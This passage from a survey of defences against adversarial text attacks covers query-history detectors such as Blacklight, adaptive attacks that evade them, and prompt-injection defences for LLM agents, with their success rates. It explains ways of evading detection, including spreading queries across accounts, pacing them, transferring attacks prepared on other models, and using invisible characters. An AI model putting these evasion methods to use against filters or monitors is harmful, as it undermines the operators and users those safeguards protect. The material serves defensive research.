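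Detectors based on the model's reaction seem to take more effort to avoid, judging by the few tests available. In Yoo and colleagues' test of RDE, the attacker needed about a quarter more queries to continue after the label flipped, but the test was only partly adaptive because the attacker never consulted RDE. Raina and Gales' attacker did consult the detector and was hindered far more. The main results for WDR and Zhu and colleagues' RTD-Guard come from static attacks. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) has since presented an attack aimed at WDR, frequency-guided substitution and a third detector, UAPAD.

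Restoration methods have faced tougher tests than most detectors, because an attacker who queries a classifier with restoration in place is automatically attacking the whole system, as TextFooler did with Li, Song and Qiu's purification. The attacker must find changes that survive correction, and random refilling makes each of the classifier's answers less informative. Robust Encodings makes the attacker's task hardest, since pushing accuracy below the guaranteed level requires going beyond the permitted misspellings, for example by using synonyms.

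### Static and adaptive results side by side

Few studies report both kinds of result for many defences at once. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) does so for hidden instructions (prompt injection). The paper's own detector, CAD, checks each sentence in the context of the user's request and the surrounding text, and deletes the sentences it flags as malicious.

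The static attack used one fixed style of wording. The adaptive attacker knew neither the detector nor its threshold, but could try wordings on the defended agent and improve them. The table shows some results for an agent running on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Static attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
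| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Segment | 57.1% | 53.8% | 22.9% |

CAD and PIGuard both block the static attack every time. Once the attacker adapts, PIGuard lets through more than three times as many attacks as CAD and does worse than Progent, which did worse against the static attack. Progent limits what the agent can do rather than trying to recognise malicious text, which may be why rewording the attack made no difference to it.

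The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed wording against the undefended agent and much worse against Segment. A real attacker can use whichever works better, so an operator should go by the higher of the two figures, which for Segment is 53.8%.

Liu and colleagues also trained CAD on paraphrased attacks. This reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on the same benchmark to zero, but also modestly reduced the number of completed tasks. On a harder benchmark, the training kept the attack success rate below 10%.

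These rates are for injected instructions and don't carry over to perturbed film reviews, where the attacker has much less freedom. An injected instruction can be completely reworded as long as the agent still obeys it, but a perturbed review has to stay close to a given text and flip its label. A static score of zero is still compatible with an adaptive score of 27%, even when the attacker sees only responses, and that lesson does apply to reviews.

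### Catching the search

The best defense against adaptive attackers is to detect their search for an adversarial text instead of the finished text. TextFooler needs 166 queries for an average short film review, and nearly all of them are copies of the review with a word missing or replaced. Honest users rarely send such a series. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of queries and flagging sequences that look like the construction of an adversarial input. It also introduces attacks that disguise the queries.

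Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) built a faster version, *Blacklight*, first for images and then for text. The system turns each word into a list of numbers, rounds them, and slides a window along the result. It converts each window into a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the window's content, and keeps a selection of the hashes as the text's fingerprint. It flags a new query if at least half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

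A simplified version with windows of three whole words shows why this works. "The acting is terrible and the plot goes nowhere" has seven windows. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" changes three of them and leaves four, so the new text matches the old one. If the attacker then replaces "nowhere" too, only three of the original seven windows remain, which is less than half. But because the attacker changed one word at a time, the newest text shares six of its seven windows with the previous query.

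On IMDb reviews, Blacklight detected every attack by TextFooler, TextBugger and a third method that uses only labels. It detected attacks at the second query on average and flagged at least 99.7% of attack queries. When the system rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded. Without Blacklight, the attacks succeeded 86–100% of the time. It flagged 0.49% of clean queries. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) reported a detection rate above 99.9% for another text detector that works from the query history.

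The false-positive rate would probably be higher in many real services, where texts are more alike than film reviews written by different people. A spam filter receives thousands of copies of the same newsletter, and a complaints service receives letters based on one template. An honest writer may also submit several drafts. A looser definition of "similar" catches more disguised queries but also flags more honest ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for systems of this kind and shows how those limits depend on the false-positive rate.

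### Adaptive attacks on the query history

Query detectors then followed the same pattern as the image detectors of 2017. Li, Shan and colleagues had tested Blacklight on images against attackers who knew its settings, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Other researchers later developed OARS, an attack in which the attacker uses the system's rejections to learn how different queries must be from one another to avoid detection. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured OARS's success rate at 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, a similar system.

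Their own system lowered this to 4.08%. It links each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attacker's search repeatedly spreads out from one point and then moves forward, and the system can detect this pattern even when no two queries are similar enough to trigger an alarm. The reported false-positive rate was 0.04%.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, also check whether each input depends on the model's last answer, as an attacker's inputs do. This helps distinguish attacks from harmless inputs that can look like them, such as similar frames from a security camera. They detected all the attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an existing system. The check should suit text too, since an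 honest writer revising a letter usually can't see the filter's confidence and has no reason to follow it.

All these adaptive results are for images, and none of the studies tested OARS on text. Attackers probably have less room to disguise their queries on text, because each query must still reveal something about the particular review being altered.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which uses query sequences to detect attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions over several turns. In mixed traffic, it detected 91–100% of attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones, taking about 33 milliseconds per query. Two adaptive attacks against it recovered the exact instructions at most 1% of the time.

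### Many accounts, and attacks prepared elsewhere

An attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. This defeats Chen and colleagues' original system, which compared queries only within an account. AdvGuard tracks single sessions, and Nayan and colleagues make no claims about cooperating accounts. Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker, but the system has to store fingerprints of everyone's messages.

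The store also can't grow forever, so in the 2020 version of *Blacklight* the operator clears it every day or two. An attacker who sent one query per day could avoid having two similar queries in the store at once, but a 166-query search would then take five and a half months. That is too slow for a phishing campaign, though perhaps not for someone with a single valuable target.

A more serious limit is that the attacker may develop the text on another model and send only the finished version to the protected service, so the history contains nothing similar to it. Li, Shan and colleagues regard such attacks as a lesser threat because they succeed less often and because training on adversarial examples helps against them, but their evidence is from images. On text, *From Insight to Exploit* found that perturbations written with one language model also fooled others, and anyone can download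 open spam classifiers to practise on. Transfer is still unreliable, as the slowdown attacks on multi-exit models showed, so an attacker may have to send several finished texts before one works. These texts don't resemble each other if they alter different messages.

The simplest attacks require no search. The invisible and look-alike characters that defeated the spam apps in Salman and colleagues' tests work without feedback from the filter, so an attacker's first query can be the attack. Character normalisation stops many of these attacks. However, a correctly spelled adversarial text prepared on another model gets past both normalisation and checks on the query history, so the operator has to detect it from the text and the model's response to it.
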